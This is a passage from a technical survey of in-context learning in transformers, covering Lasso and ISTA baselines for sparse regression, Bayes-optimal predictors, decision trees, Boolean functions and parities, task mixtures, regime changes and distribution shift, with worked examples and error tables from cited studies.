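where α sets the strength of the penalty. To see why this produces exact zeros, consider a single weight w and suppose that the squared-error part is ½(w − z)², so z would be the best weight without a penalty. A squared penalty, as in ridge regression, gets flatter as w approaches zero, so it shrinks the weight without ever removing it. The slope of α|w| is α however small w is. If z lies between −α and α, the penalty outweighs the gain in fit from any nonzero weight, and the minimum is at exactly zero. Otherwise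 the minimum is at z moved towards zero by α. This rule is called soft-thresholding. With α = 0.5, it turns 2 into 1.5 and 0.3 into 0.

When several weights interact, the Lasso has no closed formula. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, describe a popular way to solve it, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Each iteration takes a gradient step on the squared error and then soft-thresholds every weight:

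w ← S( w − (η/k)Xᵀ(Xw − y) ), where S is soft-thresholding by ηα.

If the inputs are still (1, 0) and (1, 1) from the worked prompt but the true weights are (2, 0), both labels are 2. With η = 0.5 and α = 1, the gradient step from zero gives (1, 0.5). Soft-thresholding by 0.5 then gives (0.5, 0), which removes the irrelevant weight. The next iterations give (0.75, 0) and (0.875, 0), and the sequence converges to (1, 0).

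The Lasso recovers the right support here but halves the weight. For any α below 2, the solution for this prompt is (2 − α, 0), so a smaller penalty shrinks the weight less. Ridge regression with λ = 1 also shrinks the first weight but leaves some weight on the second coordinate, giving (1.2, 0.4).

### The transformer's errors and the Lasso's tuning

The table gives normalised errors for the 3-in-20 task. The least-squares row comes from the formula above, and Garg and colleagues measured the other two.

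| Method | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lasso, α = 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.09 |

With 10 examples, the transformer's error is less than a fifth of the lowest error any label-linear method can reach. It reaches this error in a single pass, whereas the Lasso runs an iterative optimisation for each prompt.

The transformer's small lead at 5 examples is less certain. Garg and colleagues tried five Lasso penalties, from 0.0001 to 1 in factors of ten, and used 0.01 at every prompt length because it had the lowest error with 10 examples. But the best penalty changes with the prompt length. With one example, a penalty this small puts nearly all the weight on the coordinate where the input is largest. The expected error is then about 1.1, which is worse than always predicting zero, and a much larger penalty would avoid most of the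 excess error. A penalty chosen for 10 examples may also be too small for 5.

The lead of 0.04 is also close to the sampling error. An average error near 0.6 over 1,280 prompts has a standard error of at least 0.03, though a comparison on shared prompts would be more precise. At 10 examples the tuning favours the Lasso, but the grid of penalties is coarse, so a penalty between two grid points might reduce its error further. The figures support calling the two methods about equally accurate, but not ranking them.

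*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* repeated the experiment, again using one Lasso penalty for all prompt lengths, and recovered the weights behind the model's predictions. On long enough prompts, these weights agreed with the Lasso's. On short prompts they were closer to the least-squares weights, perhaps only because both sets were near zero. In a plot of the recovered weights for one test function, the nonzero positions stood out once the prompt had more than 10 examples.

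### The optimal predictor for sparse tasks

The Lasso is not the Bayes-optimal predictor for these tasks. It returns the most probable weight vector under a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, but the tasks have exactly three nonzero weights, each drawn from a normal distribution. Even with the correct prior, minimizing expected squared error would require the posterior mean rather than the most probable weight vector.

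That mean has an explicit form. There are 20·19·18/6 = 1,140 possible supports, all equally likely before the examples. For a given support T, the problem is ordinary regression with three unknowns. The optimal weight vector averages the solutions:

ŵ = Σ p_T ŵ_T, summed over all 1,140 supports,

where ŵ_T is ridge regression on the coordinates in T, with λ = σ² and zeros elsewhere. Without noise, it is least squares on those coordinates. The probability of a support depends on how well it explains the labels:

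p_T ∝ det(C_T)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ yᵀC_T⁻¹y), with C_T = X_T X_Tᵀ + σ²I.

Here X_T contains the three columns of X that belong to T. This is a special case of a formula in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* for mixtures of function classes, with each support treated as a class. (When the labels have no noise and k is greater than 3, C_T has no inverse, and one takes the limit as σ goes to zero.)

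The earlier example, with input (1, 2) and label 2, shows how the average differs from the other methods. Suppose exactly one of the two weights is nonzero and comes from a standard normal distribution. The candidate (2, 0) has probability 0.31, against 0.69 for (0, 1), because a weight of 2 is unusually large. The optimal estimate is the average of the candidates weighted by these probabilities, about (0.62, 0.69), which has no zeros even though each candidate has one. Least squares returns (0.4, 0.8), and the Lasso with a very small penalty returns almost exactly (0, 1).

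*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* describes the optimal predictor for sparse regression as apparently intractable and uses the Lasso instead. With three nonzero weights out of 20, however, computing the optimal predictor takes only 1,140 small regressions per prompt, one for each possible support. With 10 nonzero weights out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible supports, so the average over them would have to be approximated, for instance by sampling. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to produce such samples for several common statistical models, and the samples were similar in quality to those of standard methods.

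With noiseless labels, three wrong coordinates can always fit three labels but almost never a fourth. From four examples on, only the true support fits exactly, so the optimal error is zero. The transformer's errors of 0.58 and 0.09 are therefore entirely avoidable in principle, as are the Lasso's. Since excess error equals the SPD from the Bayes-optimal predictor, the transformer's errors also measure how far its predictions are from optimal ones. The transformer came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor on ordinary regression, but not on short sparse prompts.

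*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* noted that agreement with the Lasso would be consistent with Bayesian prediction if the Lasso's weights were close to the posterior mean, but it left open whether they are. With 5 noiseless examples they are not close, because the Lasso's error is 0.62 and the posterior mean's is zero.

Using the exact optimum on very short prompts would require high numerical precision. With 4 examples, the best of the 680 supports that share no coordinate with the true one typically leaves about 0.1% of the label vector's length unexplained, so slight rounding or noise could hide the true support. This residual rises to roughly 3% with 5 examples and 35% with 10. Limited precision might therefore explain much of the transformer's error at 5 examples, but it is a poor explanation at 10, where the error seems more likely to come from the difficulty of searching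 through the supports.

Comparing the transformer with the 1,140-term average would be most informative on noisy prompts, where the optimal error is above zero and reaching it no longer requires extreme precision. Measuring the SPD between the transformer's predictions and those of this average, the Lasso and least squares would show which method the transformer matches most closely.

In a related task from *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, where every weight was either +1 or −1, the transformer again matched a practical optimisation method instead of the exact optimum. Its errors closely followed those of a method that picks, among the weight vectors that fit the examples, the one whose largest absolute entry is smallest. That method needs about 10 examples in 20 dimensions, although in principle one noiseless example is enough, since almost surely no two of the million or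 so possible weight vectors give the same label.

### Soft-thresholding in a transformer layer

A transformer layer has the right parts for an ISTA iteration. Attention can compute the gradient step, as in the constructions for ordinary regression, and the feed-forward network can do the soft-thresholding. It needs only the function ReLU(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

soft-threshold of z by θ = ReLU(z − θ) − ReLU(−z − θ).

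*Transformers as Statisticians* uses this idea to prove that a transformer can approximate the Lasso with at most two attention heads per layer and a ReLU in place of the softmax. The construction uses about βB²/ε layers, where β is an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/k, B is at least twice the length of the Lasso solution, and ε is the permitted gap between the Lasso objective and its minimum. For the 3-in-20 task with 10 examples, β is about 6 and B² about 12, so a gap of 0.1 would take roughly 700 layers. Garg and colleagues' model has only 12 layers, so although the theorem shows that a transformer can do the computation, the construction is not a plausible description of that model.

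A second theorem in the same work requires fewer layers when the labels are noisy. The transformer's expected squared error exceeds the noise variance σ² by an amount proportional to s log(d)/k, where s is the number of nonzero weights. For least squares, the excess is proportional to d/k. However, the required depth grows in proportion to 1/σ², so the guarantee does not cover noiseless tasks.

A third theorem shows that, given enough training prompts, the transformer with the lowest training loss in a suitable class has a similarly small error. Gradient-based training may not find that transformer, so the theorems establish that transformers can perform Lasso in context, but not that they learn to do so.

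### Learned steps and thresholds

ISTA needs many iterations because the bound on the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of iterations. Learned ISTA (LISTA) methods speed it up by training the step matrices and thresholds on many sparse problems. The older versions work only when all problems share the same inputs X, so they don't suit in-context learning, where every prompt has new inputs.

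Liu and colleagues construct a transformer that avoids this restriction. Layer j carries out

w ← S_j( w − (1/(2k + 1)) M_j Xᵀ(Xw − y) ),

where training fixes the matrix M_j and the threshold in S_j, but X comes from the prompt. They prove that the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per layer, which is much faster than 1/K. The proof ties M_j to the covariance of the inputs. For standard normal inputs, a multiple of the identity matrix is enough, so each layer is an ordinary ISTA iteration with its own step size and threshold.

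The guarantee applies only when the prompt has at least

8(4s − 2)² · log(ds/δ) / c

examples, where δ is the permitted probability of failure and c is an unspecified constant. For s = 3, d = 20 and δ = 0.1, this is about 5,100/c. The experiments used 10 examples, so the theorem covers them only if c is above 500.

In those experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two 12-layer transformers on the noiseless 3-in-20 task. One was a GPT-2-style model, and the other was a small model whose input format reserved space for a running estimate of w, as the construction requires. They compared both with 12 iterations of several algorithms. On new inputs, the GPT-2-style model had the lowest error, followed by the small transformer, Liu and colleagues' own version of LISTA, and then plain ISTA and an accelerated variant. The older versions of LISTA did worst, although they performed about as well as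 the small transformer when the test reused the training inputs.

This comparison measures speed. Twelve iterations of ISTA may stop well short of the Lasso solution, so a model that outperforms them may still be no more accurate than the Lasso. In Garg and colleagues' test, the full Lasso was about as accurate as the transformer.

Liu and colleagues then restricted the nonzero weights to the first 10 coordinates in both training and testing. Both transformers improved greatly, while most of the other methods barely changed. When Liu and colleagues built the restriction into their own algorithm, its error fell almost tenfold to about 0.07, close to that of the small transformer. The transformers had therefore learned during training which coordinates could have nonzero weights. Their error was still higher than necessary, since least squares on those coordinates would recover all 10 weights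 exactly from 10 noiseless examples.

None of these tests examined the inside of the trained networks. The learned-ISTA algorithm is provably possible and consistent with the trained models' behaviour, but other algorithms could produce the same ranking and the same benefit from a restricted support.

### What the attention heads contribute

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) examined the internals of trained models in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*. They used sparse tasks with 4 nonzero weights out of 16 and varied the noise, the number of layers and the number of heads. With few examples, the transformers beat least squares and ridge regression, and models with more heads had lower errors.

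To find out which heads mattered, they zeroed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the error rose. In the first layer no head stood out, but in each later layer one head mattered much more than the others. They then removed all but the most important head from every later layer and trained the reduced model a little further. Predictions read out from its layers were almost as accurate as those from the original, and more accurate than those from a model with a single head throughout. The extra heads were therefore useful mainly in the first layer.

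Chen and colleagues suggest that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run gradient descent on the result. In their proposed algorithm, the preparation multiplies coordinate j of every input by

r̂ⱼ = (1/k) Σ xᵢⱼyᵢ,

which is the averaging estimator's weight for that coordinate. Coordinates that vary with the label become larger, and irrelevant ones become smaller.

For the prompt with true weights (2, 0), r̂ is (2, 1). One ordinary gradient step from zero gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1. After the rescaling, one step gives a ratio of 8 to 1, because each final weight is proportional to the cube of r̂ⱼ. This makes the irrelevant weight much smaller relative to the other, though not exactly zero as soft-thresholding would. The cube also makes the prediction non-linear in the labels, and any method must be non-linear in the labels to beat least squares here.

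Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer can run this algorithm and that its error can be far below that of ridge regression. The error can match the Lasso's up to logarithmic factors when examples outnumber dimensions, but is higher when they don't. The proof requires on the order of t²s³d^(2/3) examples for t gradient steps. Ignoring constants, a single step with s = 4 and d = 16 takes about 400 examples, so the theorem does not explain the advantage that the trained models had on short prompts.

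To test whether trained models prepare the data, Chen and colleagues ran gradient descent on the first layer's output vectors instead of the original inputs. Gradient descent reached a lower error on vectors from models with 4 or 8 heads than on those from a one-head model. This suggests that the extra heads produce a more useful representation, but many kinds of preparation could do that. The proof also uses one head per coordinate, or 16 here, which is more than these trained models had.

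These transformers therefore learned to divide the work between the first layer and the remaining layers, but the particular rescaling is only a possible explanation for this division. A more direct test would be to look for the products r̂ⱼxⱼ in the first layer's output and alter them.

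## Trees, neural networks, Boolean functions and mixed tasks

For linear regression, an experimenter can compute the best possible predictions. No model can beat these on average, so any gap in average error shows how far a transformer falls short. For many other function classes, nobody has a practical way to compute the best predictions, so the baseline is a heuristic, a method that usually works well but may be far from optimal. A transformer that beats the heuristic may do so only because the heuristic suits the task badly, and one that ties with it may be equally far from optimal.

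### Decision trees

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on decision trees of depth 4 with 20-dimensional inputs. Each input follows a path through four tests, each on the sign of one coordinate, and the leaf at the end of the path holds its label. For every tree, they drew the coordinates of the 15 tests at random and the values of the 16 leaves from a standard normal distribution.

They compared the transformer with two standard heuristics. Greedy tree learning picks the split that most reduces the variance of the labels within the two resulting groups, then repeats this within each group without revisiting earlier splits. XGBoost, a widely used program, adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives normalised errors with 100 examples.

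| Method | Full inputs | Signs of the inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Garg and colleagues tried seven depth limits for the greedy learner and several hundred settings for XGBoost, and kept those that performed best at this prompt length. More importantly, the transformer had trained on 32 million trees of exactly this kind, while the heuristics are meant for trees in general.

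A tree with a single test and two-dimensional inputs shows how much this can matter. Suppose the examples are

(0.3, −1.2) → 0.7; (1.5, 0.4) → 0.7; (−0.8, 0.9) → −1.1.

If the test must depend on a sign, only the first coordinate separates the two labels, so the answer for the query (−0.2, −0.5) is −1.1. The greedy learner also has to choose a threshold. It can split the first coordinate halfway between −0.8 and 0.3, or the second halfway between 0.4 and 0.9. Both splits fit the examples perfectly but give 0.7 for the query. When the learner receives only the signs, it finds the right split.

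The signs still leave out some useful information. Leaf values are continuous and the labels have no noise, so two examples with the same label almost certainly share a leaf, which rules out any test that separates them. Greedy learning ignores this and uses only the variance. At the root, the correct test removes about a fifteenth of the label variance on average. With 100 examples, the best of several irrelevant coordinates removes almost as much by chance.

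A baseline for this distribution can use all of this information without listing the 20¹⁵ ways to choose the tests. Fixing the root's coordinate splits the examples into two groups, each a separate problem of depth 3. The number of trees that fit is the sum, over the 20 coordinates, of the product of the two groups' counts. Repeating this down to the leaves involves only about 87,000 distinct regions. All the trees that fit are equally probable, so the optimal prediction is the average of their predictions, counting 0 for a tree that puts the query in a leaf without examples.

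A rough estimate of this predictor's error with 100 examples is 0.01 to 0.02. The transformer is therefore much better than the heuristics, but its error is probably still several times the optimum. Garg and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the model might yield new, more sample-efficient algorithms for learning trees. That would require the model's procedure to also work on trees with other thresholds or depths, which they did not test.

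### Two-layer neural networks

Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on functions of the form

f(x) = Σ αᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

with 100 terms and random normal weights. The baseline was a network of the same form, which they trained from scratch on each prompt's examples with 5,000 steps of Adam. With 100 examples, both methods had an error of 0.17.

The network has 2,100 weights, so 100 examples cannot determine them, and the baseline's predictions depend on its starting weights and training settings. Garg and colleagues compared only the two methods' errors, so the predictions may still differ.

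The 0.17 can be compared with the error of a simpler baseline, least squares with an added constant. Since ReLU(z) is z/2 + |z|/2, a linear function accounts for half of the average squared label, a constant for another 32%, and everything else for 18%. This baseline would therefore have an error of about 0.23 with 100 examples. The transformer and the trained network do better, but a linear fit is enough for most of their reduction in error.

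This also helps explain why the same transformer could predict linear functions without having been trained on them. Linear functions belong to the class because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

| Method | 20 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on networks | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Network trained on the prompt | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

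The transformer needs many more examples than least squares, as expected, since it must also allow for non-linear functions. Its errors are close to those of the trained network, for which Garg and colleagues chose a new learning rate on linear data.

### Boolean functions

Boolean functions take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. Learning theorists have studied them for decades, so the best achievable accuracy is known for some classes, even if the method for reaching it is hard to learn. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on several classes of Boolean functions and measured accuracy on the last input of prompts with 70 to 140 inputs.

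A conjunction, such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0", is true when all of its conditions hold. A 3-DNF is true when at least one of its three conjunctions is true. The majority functions return the most common value within an unknown subset of the bits. Threshold functions and halfspaces compare a weighted sum of the bits with a cutoff. A parity is 1 when an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

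| Class | Constant answer | Averaging | Nearest neighbour | Network trained on the prompt | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, 28 bits | 69.9 | 68.2 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| 3-DNF, 28 bits | 55.6 | 70.3 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Majority, 28 bits | 55.5 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Threshold, 28 bits | 50.5 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| Halfspaces, 20 bits | 51.4 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
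| Parity of 2 in 10 bits | 50.6 | 48.5 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
| Parity of 3 in 20 bits | 50.0 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 49.1 |

On conjunctions, the transformer needed about as many examples as a classic algorithm that starts with every possible condition and deletes those that a positive example violates. With three bits, the positive examples 101 and 111 leave only "bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 1". The transformer did equally well on disjunctions, which use "or" instead of "and". On threshold functions and halfspaces, it was more accurate than both simple baselines but less accurate than a network trained on the prompt, so the examples allow higher accuracy than it reached.

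Which of the two simple baselines does better depends on the function class. Averaging does better on majorities and halfspaces, where each relevant bit pushes the answer in a fixed direction, and the neighbour rule does better on conjunctions. An experiment that included only one of them could easily overstate the transformer's advantage. The transformer could also reproduce the neighbour rule. When Bhattamishra and colleagues generated labels with that rule, the transformer reached 100%, while the four other architectures they tried scored between 79% and 91%.

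### The failure on parities

On parities with 2 relevant bits out of 10, the usual ranking reverses. Copying the nearest example's label is right 81.7% of the time, while the transformer is close to chance. The neighbour rule succeeds because 139 examples cover a 10-bit space fairly densely. The nearest example most often differs from the query in a single bit, and only one time in five is that bit one of the two that affect the label. With 20 bits, the neighbour rule's advantage almost disappears.

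The examples contain more than enough information to identify the parity. There are 45 parities of 2 bits out of 10, and ten examples usually rule out all but the right one. For 3 bits out of 20 there are 1,140 candidates, the same as the number of possible supports in the sparse regression task, where the transformer did well. But each relevant coordinate in sparse regression is correlated with the label by itself, whereas the label of a parity is uncorrelated with any single bit and with any combination that leaves out a relevant bit. A partly correct guess therefore brings no improvement that training could build on. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the gradients fell almost to zero after a few training iterations, though they leave the exact cause open.

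Later results suggest the obstacle is training rather than the architecture. Kim and colleagues shortened the loss plateau for 2-bit parities by adding linear regression to the training mix, and for 3-bit parities by adding quadratic regression. The chance-level scores of 2023 may therefore come from runs that stopped during a plateau. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) used examples that included both the intermediate steps and the final parity. With these examples, a standard transformer needed a number of training tasks roughly proportional to the number of bits, and solved parities that were absent from training.

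Better examples can help too. A teaching sequence is a short list of examples that only one function in the class fits. For a sparse parity, it contains one example per relevant bit, with that bit set to 1 and all others to 0. Transformers trained on prompts that began with such sequences predicted perfectly after the sequence, although these examples almost directly reveal which bits are relevant.

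### Prompts from mixed sources

Bhattamishra and colleagues also used teaching sequences to test whether one model can apply two methods. A transformer trained on ordinary conjunction prompts could not exploit a teaching sequence, and one trained only with teaching sequences did badly without them. A single model trained on an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt did nearly as well on each kind as the model trained only on that kind.

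*Transformers as Statisticians* calls this ability algorithm selection and gives two ways to build it into a transformer. In one, the network sets aside some of the examples, fits several candidate methods to the rest and uses whichever predicts the held-out labels best. In the other, it chooses a method by running a quick check on the prompt. For instance, it uses logistic regression if all the labels are 0 or 1 and least squares otherwise.

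The accompanying experiments trained a transformer on a mixture of linear regression and linear classification. It nearly matched least squares on the regression tasks and logistic regression on the classification tasks. These tasks are easy to tell apart, since any label other than the two class labels means the task is regression. Identifying the task is harder in a mixture of regression tasks with noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5. On this mixture, the transformer came close to ridge regression with the right penalty for each noise level. With 20 examples it beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty, so it was adjusting to the noise in each prompt. The errors don't show whether it did so by validation or by Bayesian averaging.

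Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on a mixture of dense linear functions of 20 coordinates and sparse ones that use only 2. It did about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone, while the models trained on one class did poorly on the other. In smaller models, the mixture hurt accuracy on sparse prompts more than on dense ones.

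They then gave the mixed model 16 examples from functions with intermediate numbers of nonzero weights. When the functions had around 4, its predictions lay between those of the two specialists. An exact Bayesian predictor for the training mixture would put all the probability on the dense class, because no vector with 2 nonzero weights fits 16 noiseless labels from a function with 4. The model's selection is softer, perhaps because it cannot distinguish a close fit from an exact one.

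Selecting between function classes was not enough for functions outside the training mixture. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another model on straight lines and cosine waves in one dimension. It fitted either kind well, but its predictions became erratic for sums of the two in which both parts mattered. They also broke down for wave frequencies so rare that only about 100 of a billion training prompts would have contained them. The failure on sums shows that the model had not learned to combine the two classes. It does not count against a Bayesian account of the model, because the training mixture gives such sums zero probability and so defines no optimal answer for them.

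Other work compares how models select among task families with an exact optimum. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) used three families of regression tasks, one linear and two built on non-linear transformations of the inputs. The transformer's error stayed close to that of the exact Bayesian predictor for the mixture, and after a few examples it approached that of an oracle given the true family in advance. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) argues that matching a learning algorithm's accuracy does not show that a model weighs the classes as a Bayesian would, so it compares the probabilities the model implicitly assigns to the classes with the exact ones.

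### A change of task within the prompt

The task can also change partway through a prompt. For *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which one weight vector generates the labels up to a change point and another generates the rest. The change came at a random position between 10 and 20 in training, and always after example 12 in testing.

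The two main baselines are an oracle and Bayesian model averaging. The oracle receives the true change point and fits only the examples from the current task. The plots label it least squares, but the paper defines it as ridge regression. Bayesian model averaging, which does not receive the change point, makes a ridge prediction for each possible position and weights each prediction by the probability of that position given the labels.

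Suppose, in one dimension, that every input is 1, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the labels are 2, 0.5 and −1. The change came after either the first or the second example, with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63 given the labels. Ridge regression on the examples after the change predicts −0.22 in the first case and −0.80 in the second, so the weighted average is −0.59. If the change really came after the second example, the oracle predicts −0.80. Ridge regression on all three labels, which ignores the change, predicts 0.46.

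Models that received the change point in advance closely matched the oracle. Models that received only the range of possible positions tracked Bayesian averaging. In a related experiment on sequences from linear dynamical systems, models without any hint did too. At the change, the uninformed models made large errors because they were still relying on the old task, and they needed several new examples to recover. They were also less accurate just before it, since they had to allow for a change that might already have happened.

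In a further test, the new weights were close to the old ones with their signs reversed, so the old examples were still informative. The informed transformer used them, and it matched a baseline that reverses the old estimate and uses it as the prior mean for the new weights. Dudley and colleagues had proved that a transformer can approximate Bayesian averaging when the two tasks are unrelated. In this test, where the tasks were related, the trained transformer learned a better strategy than their construction provides.

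## Moving the test data away from the training data

Given enough noiseless examples, least squares (ŵ = X⁺y) recovers the weight vector whether the inputs are large or small, and whether they spread evenly over all directions or lie close to a few. A transformer that carried out this computation would also succeed on prompts unlike any in its training data. Such prompts can therefore help distinguish a model that runs a general method from one that only reproduces that method's predictions on familiar data.

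The baselines respond differently to larger labels than to larger inputs. If every label in a prompt becomes ten times as large, the predictions of least squares, ridge regression, a kernel smoother and gradient descent from zero grow by exactly the same factor, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. If every input becomes ten times as large instead, ridge regression acts as if its penalty were 100 times smaller, and gradient descent with a fixed learning rate may diverge because XᵀX grows by a factor of 100. A model that fails only when the inputs grow could therefore still be running gradient descent with a learning rate fixed in training, but one that fails when only the labels grow is not running any of these methods exactly.

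A fair test must also leave the best prediction for a given prompt unchanged. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out that adding label noise at test time changes it, because ridge regression then becomes optimal instead of least squares.

### Milder shifts in 20 dimensions

Garg and colleagues tested their main transformer on several kinds of unfamiliar prompt. In one test, the variance along the i-th of 20 random perpendicular directions was proportional to 1/i², so the strongest direction had 400 times the variance of the weakest. The transformer matched least squares for up to 10 examples, and then its error levelled off. The ten weakest directions contain only about 3% of an input's average squared length, so a model that handled the ten strongest perfectly and ignored the rest would have a normalised error of about 0.03. The plateau is consistent with a model that estimates the strong directions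 well and the weak ones poorly.

In another test, all the inputs in a prompt came from a random 10-dimensional subspace. The model's errors were 0.036, 0.0014 and 0.00057 with 10, 20 and 40 examples, close to those of least squares. With more than 10 examples, some inputs are weighted sums of others. This almost never happens in full-size training prompts with up to 20 examples. The early curriculum included low-dimensional inputs, but models trained without the curriculum were about as robust.

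Garg and colleagues also multiplied either the weights or the inputs by a constant. With 40 examples, the errors were:

| Factor | Weights scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Both changes multiply the labels by the same factor, so the size of the labels cannot explain why scaling the inputs raises the error more. For small inputs, the size of the query does not explain it either, because shrinking the query alone by a factor of up to 16 barely raised the error. The problem with small inputs therefore seems to come from how the model processes the example inputs. One would expect roughly this contrast between the two columns from a method with a step size or penalty fixed in training, but such a method would not explain the rise to 0.0278 when the weights triple.

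### Changing the mean and covariance of the inputs

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained models on standard normal inputs in 10 dimensions, then tested them with the mean of every coordinate moved to 2 (a mild shift) or 4 (a severe one). A typical input has a length of about 3.2 in training, 7.1 under the mild shift and 13 under the severe one. Only about one training input in four million is as long as 7.1. The eigenvalues of the average of xxᵀ are all 1 in training, but one of them rises to 41 under the mild shift and 161 under the severe one. Least squares corrects for this imbalance automatically, while gradient descent needs a far smaller learning rate than before the shift.

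They compared transformers with the set-based networks described earlier, which compute

ŷ = ψ( ρ( (1/k) Σ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ), x_query ),

where φ, ρ and ψ are ordinary feed-forward networks. If φ returned xxᵀ and xy, their averages would be XᵀX/k and Xᵀy/k, from which ρ could calculate ŵ, and ψ would only have to multiply ŵ by the query. Under the mild shift, the transformers lost accuracy gradually while the set-based networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither kind of network learned from the examples. A model's rank on familiar prompts did not predict its rank on shifted ones.

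The single layer of linear attention studied by Zhang and colleagues shows why changing the inputs can do more harm than changing the task. Its prediction is x_queryᵀΓXᵀy/k, as derived earlier, with Γ fixed in training. With many noiseless examples, Xᵀy/k approaches Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of inputs with mean zero. The prediction is then correct only if Γ is the inverse of C. Training brings Γ close to the inverse of the training covariance, so predictions remain accurate for a new w or a new query. But if every input doubles, C becomes four times as large, and the predictions become about four times the correct answers.

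Zhang and colleagues also consider training on prompts with different input covariances. This doesn't solve the problem, because the layer has a single Γ, which cannot be the inverse of all of them. In one dimension, suppose the variance is 1 in half of the prompts and 3 in the other half. The value of Γ with the lowest average error on long prompts is 5/14, which makes predictions 36% of the correct size when the variance is 1 and 107% when it is 3. A deeper network can correct for each prompt's covariance, but the experiments above suggest that it learns to do so only over a limited range.

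### Directions missing from training

Garg and colleagues trained their model on inputs from all 20 dimensions and, in their subspace test, used inputs from only 10 of them. Hill and colleagues instead drew all training inputs from a fixed 10-dimensional subspace, then tested the transformer on inputs from the perpendicular 10-dimensional subspace and from the full space. The model did well in the training subspace and very badly in the perpendicular one, although least squares works equally well in both. When they blended the two kinds of input, the error rose gradually as the perpendicular share increased. Restricting the training weights instead of the inputs gave similar results.

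Hill and colleagues tested whether the transformer performs least squares within the training subspace and ignores the rest of each input. They compared it with a baseline that projects the inputs onto that subspace and then fits the original labels. The transformer's errors differed from the baseline's, so the input components outside the subspace must disturb its computation in some way.

Training did not reward the model for handling those components well. If the same linear map reads in the inputs and the padded labels, as in the protocol of Garg and colleagues, nine of the ten missing directions never occur in training, so what the map does with them does not affect the loss. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out more generally that minimising the training loss determines the best predictor only for prompts that training can produce. On other prompts, the result depends on the architecture and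 the optimizer. When the training weights come from a subspace, failure on weights perpendicular to it is even less surprising, because the optimal predictor for that training distribution also fails on them.

Hill and colleagues also argue that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar prompts, because the transformers' error stays several orders of magnitude above that of least squares once examples outnumber dimensions. An imprecise version of least squares would also show this gap, so the failure on new directions is stronger evidence for their claim.

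They also found a way to recognise unfamiliar prompts from the network's internal vectors. For each prompt, they put the last-layer vectors at the input positions into a matrix and calculated its singular vectors, the directions in which those vectors are largest. On familiar prompts, two directions accounted for most of the variation and were nearly the same from prompt to prompt, a pattern they call a spectral signature. On unfamiliar prompts, the variation was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

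A simple statistical test based on these two directions accepted 94% of prompts from the training subspace and 19% from the perpendicular one. For a transformer trained on the full space, it accepted over 90% of both. Prompts with a weaker signature also had larger errors. A weak signature may therefore be a useful warning sign, but the presence of a signature doesn't show which algorithm the network runs.

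### Coefficients outside the training range

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) define two abilities that cannot be distinguished by testing only on prompts like those seen in training. In-distribution learning means predicting within a tolerance ε when the tasks, examples and queries come from the training distributions. Distribution-independent learning means predicting within ε for every function in the class, every query in its domain and every set of examples that determines the function. Least squares achieves distribution-independent learning for linear functions.

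They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of one variable, with a separate model for each degree from 1 to 6. Inputs and coefficients were drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. At test time the inputs stayed in that range, but the coefficients were drawn from between −σ and σ. The table gives squared errors for straight lines. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression with a kernel in place of the inner products between inputs.

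| Method | σ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Kernel smoother | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Kernel ridge, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.230 |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial kernel | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |

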